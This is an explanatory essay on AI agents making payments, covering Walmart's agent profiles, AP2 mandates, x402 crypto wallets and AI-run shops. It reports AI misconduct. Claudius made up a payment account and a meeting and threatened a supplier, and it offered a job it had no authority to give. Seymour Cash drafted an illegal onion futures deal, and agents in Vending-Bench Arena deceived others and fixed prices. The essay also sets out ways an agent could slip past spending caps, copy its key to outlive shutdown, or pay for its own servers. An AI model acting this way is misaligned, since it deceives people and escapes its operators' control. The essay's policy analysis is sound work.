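Walmart announced its Agent Profiles on October 21, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a customer registers each AI assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account. The customer can approve every purchase, which is the default, or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, though Walmart may still ask for approval of a purchase within the limit. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that customers can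 follow an agent's purchases separately from their own orders and revoke its access at any time, and that agents can't see payment card data.

The Straits Times did not report whether the cap applies to each order or to everything the agent buys. With a cap of $200 per order, an agent could spend $6,000 in 30 days by placing one order a day, whereas a total cap of $200 would limit it to $200 over the same period.

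ChatGPT Wallet at least gives a person the chance to see every item before paying. A Walmart customer who sets a cap allows purchases that they may not see until they check their order history. Walmart compares this to adding an authorized user to a credit card. The comparison may fit more closely than the company intended, because people who add a spouse or a teenager to a card know that the other person will buy things for themselves, and the card company checks the limit but not whom the purchase was for.

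Both arrangements leave the agent little room to gather resources. It can't use the card elsewhere, and the orders go through the customer's own account. Yet a rule requiring a person to approve each purchase would allow ChatGPT Wallet in its current form and forbid Walmart's caps. It would also soon restrict OpenAI, which expects users to delegate entire purchases within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. Visa had already mentioned spending limits alongside required approvals when it announced its work with OpenAI, as Schisgall reported in *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*.

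### What shoppers will allow, and approval by habit

Most shoppers would not yet let AI agents make the unreviewed purchases these companies are planning for. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, asked consumers how likely they were to let an AI agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed. Digiday reports that 31% were very or rather likely to, 67% were unlikely, and 41% would not do it at all. Among early adopters of technology, 62% would allow it.

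People are more willing to let AI act for them when they keep some control. In Okta's results for North America, only 37% of consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. Willingness passed 50% for most uses when people could approve or undo the action, according to Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026). Okta has a commercial interest in customers wanting such controls, but the direction of the result is believable and fits the Salesforce survey, in which few users of personal agents gave them unlimited access to their financial details.

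"Approve or undo" combines two different protections. The sneakers in AP2's example come with 30-day returns, so a customer who approved them carelessly can send them back. An hour of computing can't be returned once the agent has used it, and if the agent used it to copy itself to another machine, a refund would not remove the copy. For the purchases that worry safety researchers, then, nearly all the protection has to come from the approval.

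Even people who are willing to approve purchases may not do it carefully. Suppose somebody's agent buys groceries, renews subscriptions and books trains, and asks for approval five times a day. That makes about 150 requests a month, nearly all of them fine. The person will probably learn to approve them at a glance, much as people accept an app's terms of service. Face ID makes this worse in one respect, because the same gesture approves a payment and unlocks the phone. It proves that the right person was there, but not that they read the screen.

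Approval by habit is a particular problem for AP2 because the agent drafts the text that the customer signs. Suppose a customer asks for sneakers and the agent's draft mandate also includes a $20 server rental. The trusted surface would display both items accurately. If she approved without reading, the mandate would still be valid, the shops and the credential provider would accept it, and the evidence in any dispute would show that she had consented to the server. A spending cap may protect her better than asking her to approve every purchase, because she can set it once, with some thought, and it still applies when she stops paying attention.

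Ramesh expects people to keep approving purchases for now, and he described the next twelve months as the time in which consumers will come to trust agents. After that, he expects agents to become more autonomous, until people no longer see shopping and payment. If he is right, most purchases by agents will have valid permission, but no one will be watching when they happen.

### A valid mandate for the agent's own server

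Suppose the student who launched the freelancing agent uses AP2 to sign an open mandate that lets the agent buy one month of server rental from a named cloud provider, every month for a year, for no more than $30 a month and $360 in all. AP2 already supports these limits, since its payment mandates can restrict the payee, the price, the total budget, and how often the agent may pay. The agent can then keep renting the server it runs on for as long as the mandate lasts.

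AP2's specification bars an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed. This rule prevents double purchases but seems to conflict with the option of monthly payments. The monthly option is presumably intended as an exception. If it isn't, the student could sign twelve mandates in one sitting.

The cloud provider finds the rental on the list of acceptable items, the credential provider finds the payee and the price within the limits, and the cloud provider and its payment processor issue their receipts. The student has given explicit authorization, which is easier to verify than the authorization behind most office purchases. Yet this agent is paying to keep itself running, which a ban on resource acquisition would presumably be meant to stop.

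The retailer from the opening example could sign the same mandate, word for word, for the agent that processes its sales records, and the receipts would be the same. AP2 defines two limits for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates, and none concerns the purpose of a purchase or who benefits from it.

Developers could add such a limit, because the protocol allows new ones. But they would also have to supply a procedure for checking it, and it is hard to see what that would be. The sneaker shop can compare an item number with a list, but a cloud provider can't tell from an order whether the server will process sales records or keep the agent running, and in the retailer's case it might do both. A field marked "purpose" would contain whatever the agent or the student wrote in it. A false entry might help in court as evidence of deception, but it wouldn't stop the payment.

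The mandate also doesn't record whether anybody is still paying attention. Under AP2, the payment receipt goes to the agent, the credential provider and possibly the card network, and the shop's receipt goes to the agent. The student could lose interest in February and the payments would continue until the year was up. The sneaker mandate lasts one hour, and the specification recommends making the period as short as the task allows, but neither an expiry date nor the conditions themselves are compulsory. As the documentation is worded, a mandate whose only limit is the agent's key could be formally valid, although a credential provider would have good reason to refuse it.

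A legislature could tighten the rules on permission by requiring every mandate to expire within a month, so that the student would have to sign again. This would stop agents whose operators had forgotten them or died. It would be less effective when a student approves each renewal without thinking, and it would not stop an agent whose student is pleased with it and wants it to continue. The legislature could also forbid mandates that name a cloud provider, but then the retailer could no longer rent its hour of computing.

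Checking permission works well in some cases. If an agent pays with a stolen card, or spends $500 under a $200 limit, it has gone beyond what its operator agreed to, and the records would show it. Existing law already covers much of this, and the card networks have their own reasons to prevent it. Permission protects the customer whose money the agent spends, but the safety researchers are concerned about everyone else, and the customer can't consent on their behalf.

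Even the protection for customers depends on a company that can block the agent's payments. The credential provider in AP2 can refuse to release a payment token, and Visa can decline a charge. But in an AP2 sample that pays through x402, a protocol often used for cryptocurrency payments, the agent may hold the key to the funds itself. An agent with its own key and earnings could pay a cloud provider that never asks for a mandate.

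## Custody: payments signed with a key the agent can use

A shop assistant who holds the key to the till has custody, or practical control, of the cash in it. The cash belongs to the shop's owner, and the assistant may use it only to give change. The key would still let him empty the till, though doing so would break the owner's rules and the law.

With cryptocurrency, custody depends on a different kind of key. Accounts exist on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each account has an address, which anyone can see, and a private key, which signs payments from it. The network accepts a payment if the signature is valid and the balance is large enough. It doesn't check who signed, whose money it is, or whether anybody allowed the payment, and no card company can reverse it. An agent that can get payments signed with the key can therefore spend the money, with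 or without a mandate.

An agent can also work with cryptocurrency without custody. Base, a blockchain built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets people connect their accounts to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The assistant can prepare a transfer, but the account holder has to confirm every transaction in a separate window, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. An agent wallet is an account the agent can pay from without that confirmation.

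### A tenth of a cent for an exchange rate

Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 so that software could pay during an ordinary web request. The name comes from 402, a code the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for pages that cost money. Hardly anyone used the code because card companies charge a fixed fee larger than a very small price, as Visa explains in an article on agents' payments.

Suppose the student's freelancing agent needs one exchange rate for a program it is writing, and a data company sells rates for a tenth of a cent each. Under the x402 specification, the purchase goes like this:

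1. The agent's software requests the rate from the data company's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", and attaches its terms. They give the price, the coin, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit, which is 60 seconds in the specification's example. The usual coin is USDC, a stablecoin that counts in millionths of a dollar, according to FluxA's *EVM Scheme (USDC on Base)*, so the price appears as "1000".
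3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization with six entries: the payer's address, the seller's address, the amount, a start time, an expiry time, and a random number that prevents anyone from using the authorization twice.
4. The software repeats its request with the signed authorization attached.
5. The server usually passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments for sellers. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, that the wallet holds enough money, that the authorization matches the seller's terms, and that it hasn't expired. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
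6. The facilitator sends the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The program that keeps USDC balances then moves a tenth of a cent from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
7. The server delivers the exchange rate with a receipt that identifies the transaction.

The facilitator never has custody. According to x402's *Exact Scheme*, the signature covers the seller's address and the amount, so the facilitator can't send the money anywhere else. It can refuse to submit a payment, but the seller could then use another facilitator or submit the payment itself. By contrast, a customer's bank can decline a card payment, and if the customer reports the card stolen, the bank will decline it at every shop.

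### What the seller learns about the payer

The data company learns the address of the wallet that paid. It can look up every other payment the wallet has made on that blockchain, but the address has no name attached. Polygon, another blockchain that supports x402, advertises in its documentation that the exchange needs no signup or contract, so the seller has no customer record to consult.

The seller therefore doesn't learn who the student is, or even that a student is involved. It can't tell whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person made the request, what the rate is for, or whether anyone set a spending limit. The specification leaves budgets to the customer's software. Sellers can ask a customer to sign in with the wallet, but this shows only that the same wallet has returned.

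The signed authorization shows only that the signer had the key. A thief with a copy of the key could produce the same signature, and so could an agent whose operator had told it to stop spending the day before. Avalanche's *X-PAYMENT Header*, documentation from another blockchain, therefore overstates what the authorization shows by saying it "proves user consent".

Some people have tried to fill this gap with public registries where owners can declare that an agent's address is theirs. Registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most participants don't register, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs. A law could require cloud providers to identify the customers behind such payments, as banks identify account holders. Without such a law, a provider that accepts x402 has no easy way to tell the retailer's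 wallet from the student's.

### Three ways to set up the wallet

Who could freeze the freelancing agent's money depends on how the student sets up its wallet. In every case, Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving the coin. It generally does this to comply with the law, such as sanctions, and not because a customer has lost control of an agent. An agent could avoid the block by exchanging its USDC beforehand for a coin that no company issues, such as bitcoin.

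The student could use a wallet whose provider enforces spending limits, such as Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, launched in February 2026. According to *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), the private key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure, inside a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The agent requests signatures without seeing the key. The operator can cap each transaction and each session, and Coinbase's screening automatically blocks payments that look high-risk. With limits of $1 per payment and $5 per session, the agent can buy the exchange rate but not a $30 server rental.

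Other companies sell similar signing services. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes one from Turnkey that can apply value caps, limits on how often the agent pays, and lists of approved destinations when it signs. The student could put data companies on the approved list and leave out every cloud provider.

With a wallet like Coinbase's, the student could presumably freeze the money by lowering the limits, and Coinbase could freeze it by declining to sign. Reppel and Nickerson still call the wallets "non-custodial" and promise "true self-custody". They probably mean that Coinbase can't take the money for itself. A statute would need a different definition of custody, because the agent has no access to the key, Coinbase says it has no custody, and the student may be asleep while the agent spends.

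An agent could also get around a session's spending cap. According to Base's documentation, an agent signs in to a Coinbase wallet with a code sent by email, so an agent that can read the student's inbox might be able to start a new session whenever it reaches the limit. The limits also apply only to that wallet. Software can create a new key in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, so the agent could send $5 at a time to a wallet of its own with no limit. A cap alone would only slow these transfers, but a list of approved destinations would prevent them.

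Alternatively, the student could generate a key, keep a copy, and give one to the agent. The agent can then spend the whole balance on anything. Many projects do something similar, leaving the key in a file on disk or in the agent's code. This has already led to thefts and accidental losses, according to a post on Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange.

Only Circle can freeze money in this wallet, but the student can move it to another address if they act before the agent spends it. The student has to do this again whenever more money arrives, because an ordinary account's key can't be changed. If the agent has copied the key to a second server, it can keep paying after the first is shut down, and it can spend any money that clients later send to the old address. Wallets that run as programs on the blockchain, such as Safe, can avoid this problem because the owner can withdraw an agent's authority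 to sign and keep the same address.

Finally, the student could put the key where no person can reach it. In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) studied agents that run in trusted execution environments with their own private keys. They interviewed 13 people who had worked with such agents and analyzed ten recorded talks. One developer said that his team couldn't access even the email or Twitter account of its agent, which had registered and posted by itself. Hu and colleagues call these agents self-sovereign because no person controls their keys. Qu and colleagues use the term for agents that pay for their own operation, which is a separate property.

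Investors who put money into an agent's wallet want the agent to hold the key because they worry that its developer would otherwise sell everything and disappear. One interviewee explained that traders trust the agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". A developer who could freeze the money for safety could also freeze it for profit, so adding this safety feature would remove the reason many investors chose the agent.

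By default, then, only Circle can freeze the funds. Hu and colleagues list these agents as having no kill switch unless someone builds one in. Their interviewees described several ways to do that. A group can share the power to freeze an agent or approve its upgrades, so that no member can act alone. On Spore.fun, an experimental platform where agents issue their own coins and reproduce, the server stops running an agent if the market value of its coin falls for two weeks. That protects investors somewhat, but it would not stop an agent making money by harmful means.

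Most of these agents depend on other companies anyway. An interviewee who develops blockchain games said that today's agents mostly collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or their access to a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", a system's ability to reason and act toward a goal, from "execution autonomy", its ability to run without anyone interfering. A wallet by itself provides neither, since an operator can still shut down the server.

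Stopping the agent does not necessarily recover its money, however. If the student's cloud provider deletes the only machine that holds the key, the agent stops, but nobody can spend its balance. If the agent has an encrypted backup, another machine might restore both the agent and its access to the money. One interviewee said it is technically very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good. The interviewees are a small group who mostly build these systems, so their accounts are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common.

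A ban could allow agents to hold money as long as a person can also access it. This would allow the shared key and forbid the sealed one. But a blockchain doesn't record how many copies of a key exist, so the wallet would look the same if the student deleted the only human-held copy. An operator could also claim to have lost a key they still had.

The sealed environment may be the easiest of the three to inspect. Its hardware can prove that the program inside matches a published version, and investors use this proof to check that the developer has no back door. An inspector could use the same proof to check that the program lets a named person freeze the wallet.

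### Stripe's two systems

Stripe supports x402 and has also helped to build a rival to it. Stripe added x402 to its own services in February 2026, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. In April, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects, announced that it would host a new x402 Foundation developed by Coinbase, Stripe and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Coinbase contributed the protocol. The x402 Foundation began operating in July with 40 members, and Stripe was in its top tier along with Google, Amazon Web Services, Visa, Mastercard and others, according to the Linux Foundation. Stripe's Kevin Miller said the company wanted to help businesses accept payments from agents and to help agents "become economic actors on the internet".

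The rival is the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe launched in March 2026 with Tempo, a payments blockchain that Stripe built with the investment firm Paradigm. It also begins with a server sending the 402 code to request payment, but it offers more ways to pay. Visa contributed a version for cards. More than 100 services had joined at launch, according to Dune, a blockchain analytics company.

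On Tempo, an agent can pay for each request separately or open a session. In a session, the agent deposits money with a program on the blockchain, the seller keeps a running count of what the agent uses, and the program settles the total at the end, as Dune's *Agentic Payments* describes. Sessions avoid a network fee on every small payment. On Base in August 2026, the median x402-style payment was about 0.6 cents, and the network fee was roughly a fifth of that, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). The fee is therefore about a tenth of a cent, the full price of the student's exchange rate. Buying a thousand rates separately would cost about $1 in fees on top of $1 in payments, while a session would need only a few transactions.

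Sessions also affect custody, because the agent can spend no more than the deposit until something opens another session. If the agent can open one on its own, the deposit limits each seller's share but not the total. A card payment under the same protocol would go through a bank that can decline it. A ban that named particular protocols would therefore fail to separate payments by who can stop them, since the Machine Payments Protocol can carry payments both from accounts that a bank can freeze and from wallets that no person can reach.

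Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, found that the Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks. The count probably misses some use, because card payments leave no record on a blockchain.

### Why 100 million payments don't mean 100 million decisions by agents

The best-known counts of x402 transactions differ mostly because they cover different blockchains and dates. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted over 100 million on Base alone in the roughly nine months to early 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. In April 2026, Coinbase reported a total of 165 million, which apparently includes other blockchains, according to TFTC, a Bitcoin news site. Solana probably accounts for much of the difference, since the foundation behind it claimed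 nearly 65% of the year's x402 volume when the Linux Foundation made its April announcement.

Other counts fit between and around these two:

| Who counted | Up to | What they counted | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Crowdfund Insider | Early 2026 | Base only | Over 100 million | Not given |
| Dune | Mid-March 2026 | All x402 since launch | About 144 million | About $35 million |
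| Coinbase, in TFTC | April 2026 | All x402 since launch | 165 million | $50 million |
| Visa and Artemis | April 21, 2026 | x402 without fake trading and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Hodge | September 2026 | Payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

If Coinbase's total and the total from Visa and Artemis cover much the same activity, about a third of the transactions by April were tests or people trading with themselves. The number of agents is even less certain. For the same 165 million transactions, TFTC gives about 69,000 active agents and crypto.news gives more than 480,000. Perhaps the larger figure includes every wallet that ever made a payment.

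Much of the early growth in x402 transactions came from PING, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that people buy as a joke or a bet). Buyers minted new PING coins by making a small x402 payment, and they could pay again to get more. A speculator who ran a script to mint 500 times added as many transactions as 500 agents each buying one exchange rate. Transaction counts on Base jumped, and supporters of x402 could cite the increase as evidence that machines were paying machines. Activity fell when interest in PING faded, though Chainalysis found that it stayed well above the earlier level.

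Chainalysis saw some signs of more serious use. Payments of $1 or more rose from 49% of the value transferred to 95% by early 2026. Many users start by sending a test payment to themselves, and the share of these users who went on to pay somebody else quadrupled in six months. But a $20 payment is no more likely than a one-cent payment to come from an AI agent, and may be less likely, since people tend to pay in dollars rather than cents.

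Hodge tried to separate payments by agents from the rest. He started with the $52.7 million in the table and removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. His loose test then counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. His strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Over 16 months, about $1.9 million (7.5% of the $25.6 million) passed the loose test and about $150,000 (0.6%) passed the strict one.

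The tests may exclude real agents. An agent that buys the same exchange rate every hour always pays the same price, so Hodge's method would count it as a script. He acknowledges this, and the true share could be well above 7.5%. But no better estimate is possible from the blockchain alone, because a script and an agent leave identical records.

Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It counted every payment in August 2026 that used the same kind of signed authorization as x402, including many unrelated to the protocol. Its headline total was $2.6 billion, 88% of which went through one program that moves USDC between blockchains. Two repeating patterns made up 83% of the tiny payments that looked like software buying things. In one, a single wallet on Base paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second. Bitquery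 put the remainder at about 2.2 million payments a month across thousands of buyers and sellers.

Some of this commerce is real. *Coinbase calls AI payments its 'most high-conviction bet'* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, quotes Siddharth Coelho-Prabhu, who runs Coinbase's service for businesses, as saying that the first customers were using agents to buy credits for AI models, domain names, and cloud storage from Amazon or Google. These are small purchases by ordinary companies, but an agent would need the same kinds of things to keep itself running. A custody rule that cut off unidentified wallets from cloud providers would affect Coinbase's earliest customers before it affected people buying consumer goods such as shoes.

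## Delegated profit-making: shops run by AI models

Coinbase's first business customers know what they want their agents to buy, such as domain names and cloud storage. In delegated profit-making, an operator gives an agent some money, tells it to make more, and lets it choose how. The operator approves the goal once but doesn't approve each purchase. The T-shirt shop used earlier to test the red lines was imaginary, but since 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, have tried something similar with real shops.

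An agent told to make a profit never finishes its task the way a shopping agent does when the sneakers arrive, because a larger profit is always better under its instructions. A fixed starting budget also restricts the agent less, because the shop's sales replenish the budget. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000, buys stock, sells it for 30% more than it paid, and puts everything into new stock. After ten rounds it has about $13,800 and has spent about $42,600 on goods, though its operator gave it only the first $1,000. The operator could prevent this growth by withdrawing the profit after each round.

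The agent may also choose methods that its operator never considered, such as borrowing money, hiring people, or cooperating with a competitor to keep prices up. AI models running real or simulated shops have tried all three.

Delegated profit-making is closer than delegated shopping to the concern behind the proposed bans, and the people behind the shops agree. Andon Labs has spent about two years studying whether AI systems can acquire resources by running businesses, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, an article on a French site for software developers. It wants the public, researchers and policymakers to know how capable AI systems are of doing this.

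### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first of the shops, which ran for about a month in early 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. It had a small refrigerator, some baskets, and an iPad where employees could pay. Anthropic made its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 the shopkeeper and nicknamed the agent Claudius. The company partnered with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety.

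Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine and that it should make a profit by stocking popular products. It started with a fixed sum and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout, and talk to customers in Slack, a workplace chat program. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the model could not process the shop's full history at once. Anthropic told it that it could sell more than the usual office snacks.

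Claudius could write emails to wholesalers and to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. But the email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent. Claudius chose the goods and the prices, and people handled everything between ordering and stocking, presumably including paying the real suppliers.

Claudius did some of the job well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It adopted a customer's idea of taking pre-orders for unusual items. It also refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

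But Claudius was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online in the United States, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. Employees talked it into many discounts. One questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, and was offering them again within days.

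The worst losses came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and it gave at least one away. Anthropic does not state the total loss, but its chart of the shop's net value over the month falls most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

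Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. Anthropic describes this as a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact, and does not say whether anyone lost money. A rule based on custody leaves a gap here, because an agent can redirect a shop's income without a signing key or bank password if customers believe its payment instructions. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet could tell customers to send payments there.

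On March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then produced a note about a meeting that never happened, in which security had explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal.

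Anthropic does not know what caused this, but notes that Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in the setup, such as that its messages went through Slack and not email. The threat to replace Andon Labs was harmless because Claudius could not contact any other company. An agent with working email and a payment card could have hired a new supplier overnight because of an imagined argument.

### An AI manager for the AI shopkeeper

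Anthropic kept the shop open and changed much of how it worked. In this second phase, covered in Anthropic's December report *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now had a database of customers and orders, an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic itself decided to expand because employees elsewhere felt left out.

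In the second phase, Anthropic still did not let Claudius make payments, "to ensure it always checked with a human before making purchases". Claudius decided what the shop should buy, but a person could stop any purchase, so this phase falls short of delegated profit-making as defined here.

Anthropic also set up another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to manage Claudius, and gave it a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Seymour Cash praised Claudius for $408.75 in revenue and reported $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000. It then gave the remaining amount as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

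After Seymour Cash became its manager, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which Anthropic counts as entirely lost revenue. The two agents sometimes chatted all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its manager.

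One of the manager's rules was that it had to approve all financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so the approvals added little control. An inspector who read only the rules might have missed this. A rule on trade would have to specify that the approver is a person, or an operator could satisfy it with a second agent.

Anthropic reports that the shop's weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on, though it again gives charts but no total. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better models. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, especially a prompt that made Claudius research price and delivery time before answering a request. The prompt tended to raise prices and lengthen waits. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling.

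Some of the remaining mistakes would have broken the law. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions directly in January. If the price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. The deal amounted to a bet on the price of onions, and the Onion Futures Act of 1958 prohibits such bets in the United States. Neither agent objected. Seymour Cash canceled the plan after another employee pointed out the law.

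In another case, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague then pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. On a third occasion, an employee persuaded Claudius that a vote on what to name the manager had made a man called Mihir the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

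The human check on purchases would not have caught the onion contract or the job offer when Claudius or its manager proposed them, because both were promises to pay later. An agent that can send messages can make such promises without a payment card. Colleagues stopped them because the shop was in an office full of people who were watching the agent for fun. A member of the public offered a good deal on onions would have had less reason to speak up.

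### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, which measures how well a model manages a vending machine business over a simulated year. It uses no real money, so Andon Labs can give every model the same test and repeat it cheaply.

When Andon Labs launched the simulation in late 2024, every model failed. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* recounts that the best of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime in progress and declared its business metaphysically impossible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline in the simulation. Scores have since risen with each new model version and had not plateaued by September 2026. By late 2025, the best models could also run the physical machine at Anthropic profitably.

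The company that designed the test produced these results and now sells a product based on them, but Anthropic's account of its own shop shows the same improvement over the same period. Beating a person at Vending-Bench does not mean a model can run any business. Anthropic's vending machine stood in a lunchroom, while Andon Labs' later shops pay rent and full-time wages, and both lost money at first.

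In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing businesses. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, Andon Labs saw agents deceive others and collude, meaning that competitors cooperate, typically to keep prices up. For example, if two machines in the same building sell water that costs their operators $1 a bottle, competition might push the price down to $1.20. If both agents agree to charge $2.50, each earns $1.50 a bottle instead of 20 cents, and people in the building have no cheaper machine to buy from.

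Each agent in this example does what its operator asked, uses the operator's money, and pays the profit to its operator. Rules based on permission, custody or ownership would therefore not cover the agents' conduct, though competition law already prohibits firms from fixing prices together. The harm can occur while the agents remain under their operators' control, and an operator who looked only at the accounts would see a successful business.

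Anthropic took the findings into account in training Opus 4.8, which was less deceptive. So a developer can reduce deception once somebody has measured it, but most shopkeepers have no simulation to test their agent in. Operators may also not notice how well their agents trade. In April 2026 Anthropic let agents negotiate for 69 of its employees in a classified-ads market, where they completed 186 deals for about $4,000 of real goods without human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and the agents' results differed widely, but the participants could not detect the differences.

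### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a real store in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood in April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Andon Labs told Luna to turn a profit. Rent for the three years totals $270,000, nearly three times the budget, so the store can stay open for the full term only if it sells enough or Andon Labs adds money.

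Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling hiring, inventory, pricing and supplier relations while attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna also designed the brand and set the opening hours. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna also applied for credit. A rule that covered only an agent's earnings would not apply to a loan, which would have given Luna more money to spend without any sales.

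Thirteen days after the opening, Luna answered skeptics in *On Running a Real Business* who had asked which decisions people made. According to the post, the agent made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without a person approving them first. It could use the store's bank account and purchasing tools. It asked "the Board", apparently people at Andon Labs, when a tool broke or it was uncertain about strategy.

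The post is weak evidence by itself because the agent wrote it about itself to persuade people who doubted it. It claimed that Luna could "technically" fire employees, but people carried out the firing when it happened. Other reports agree, however, that Luna buys stock with a card and picks it without asking, and some of the purchases are hard to explain otherwise. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 up for sale.

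Luna interviewed about 20 applicants in calls of 5 to 15 minutes and offered some of them a job after one call, but Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer. The lab guarantees their pay and gives them normal legal protections. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab sort out the worker's pay.

The first dismissal shows how Luna and the lab divide the work. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In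 Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the people behind the project had led Luna to the decision.

According to Fortune (2026), Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs with Axel Backlund, describes its shops as having zero human "decision-makers". That seems accurate for candle orders but not for staffing. A system continuously compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts lab staff when it breaks a rule, so they can step in through Slack. Petersson said the lab would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna is therefore supervised but does not need prior approval, whereas a customer might approve an electricity payment once and never check it again.

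The store also depends heavily on the agent, so switching Luna off for safety reasons would apparently leave the store unable to take payments. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something in June, while Luna was offline. The attendant could not accept cash, a card or a payment app, because nobody had authorized it. The visitors then emailed with Luna for about two weeks. The payment links failed, and the two mugs they had bought arrived broken.

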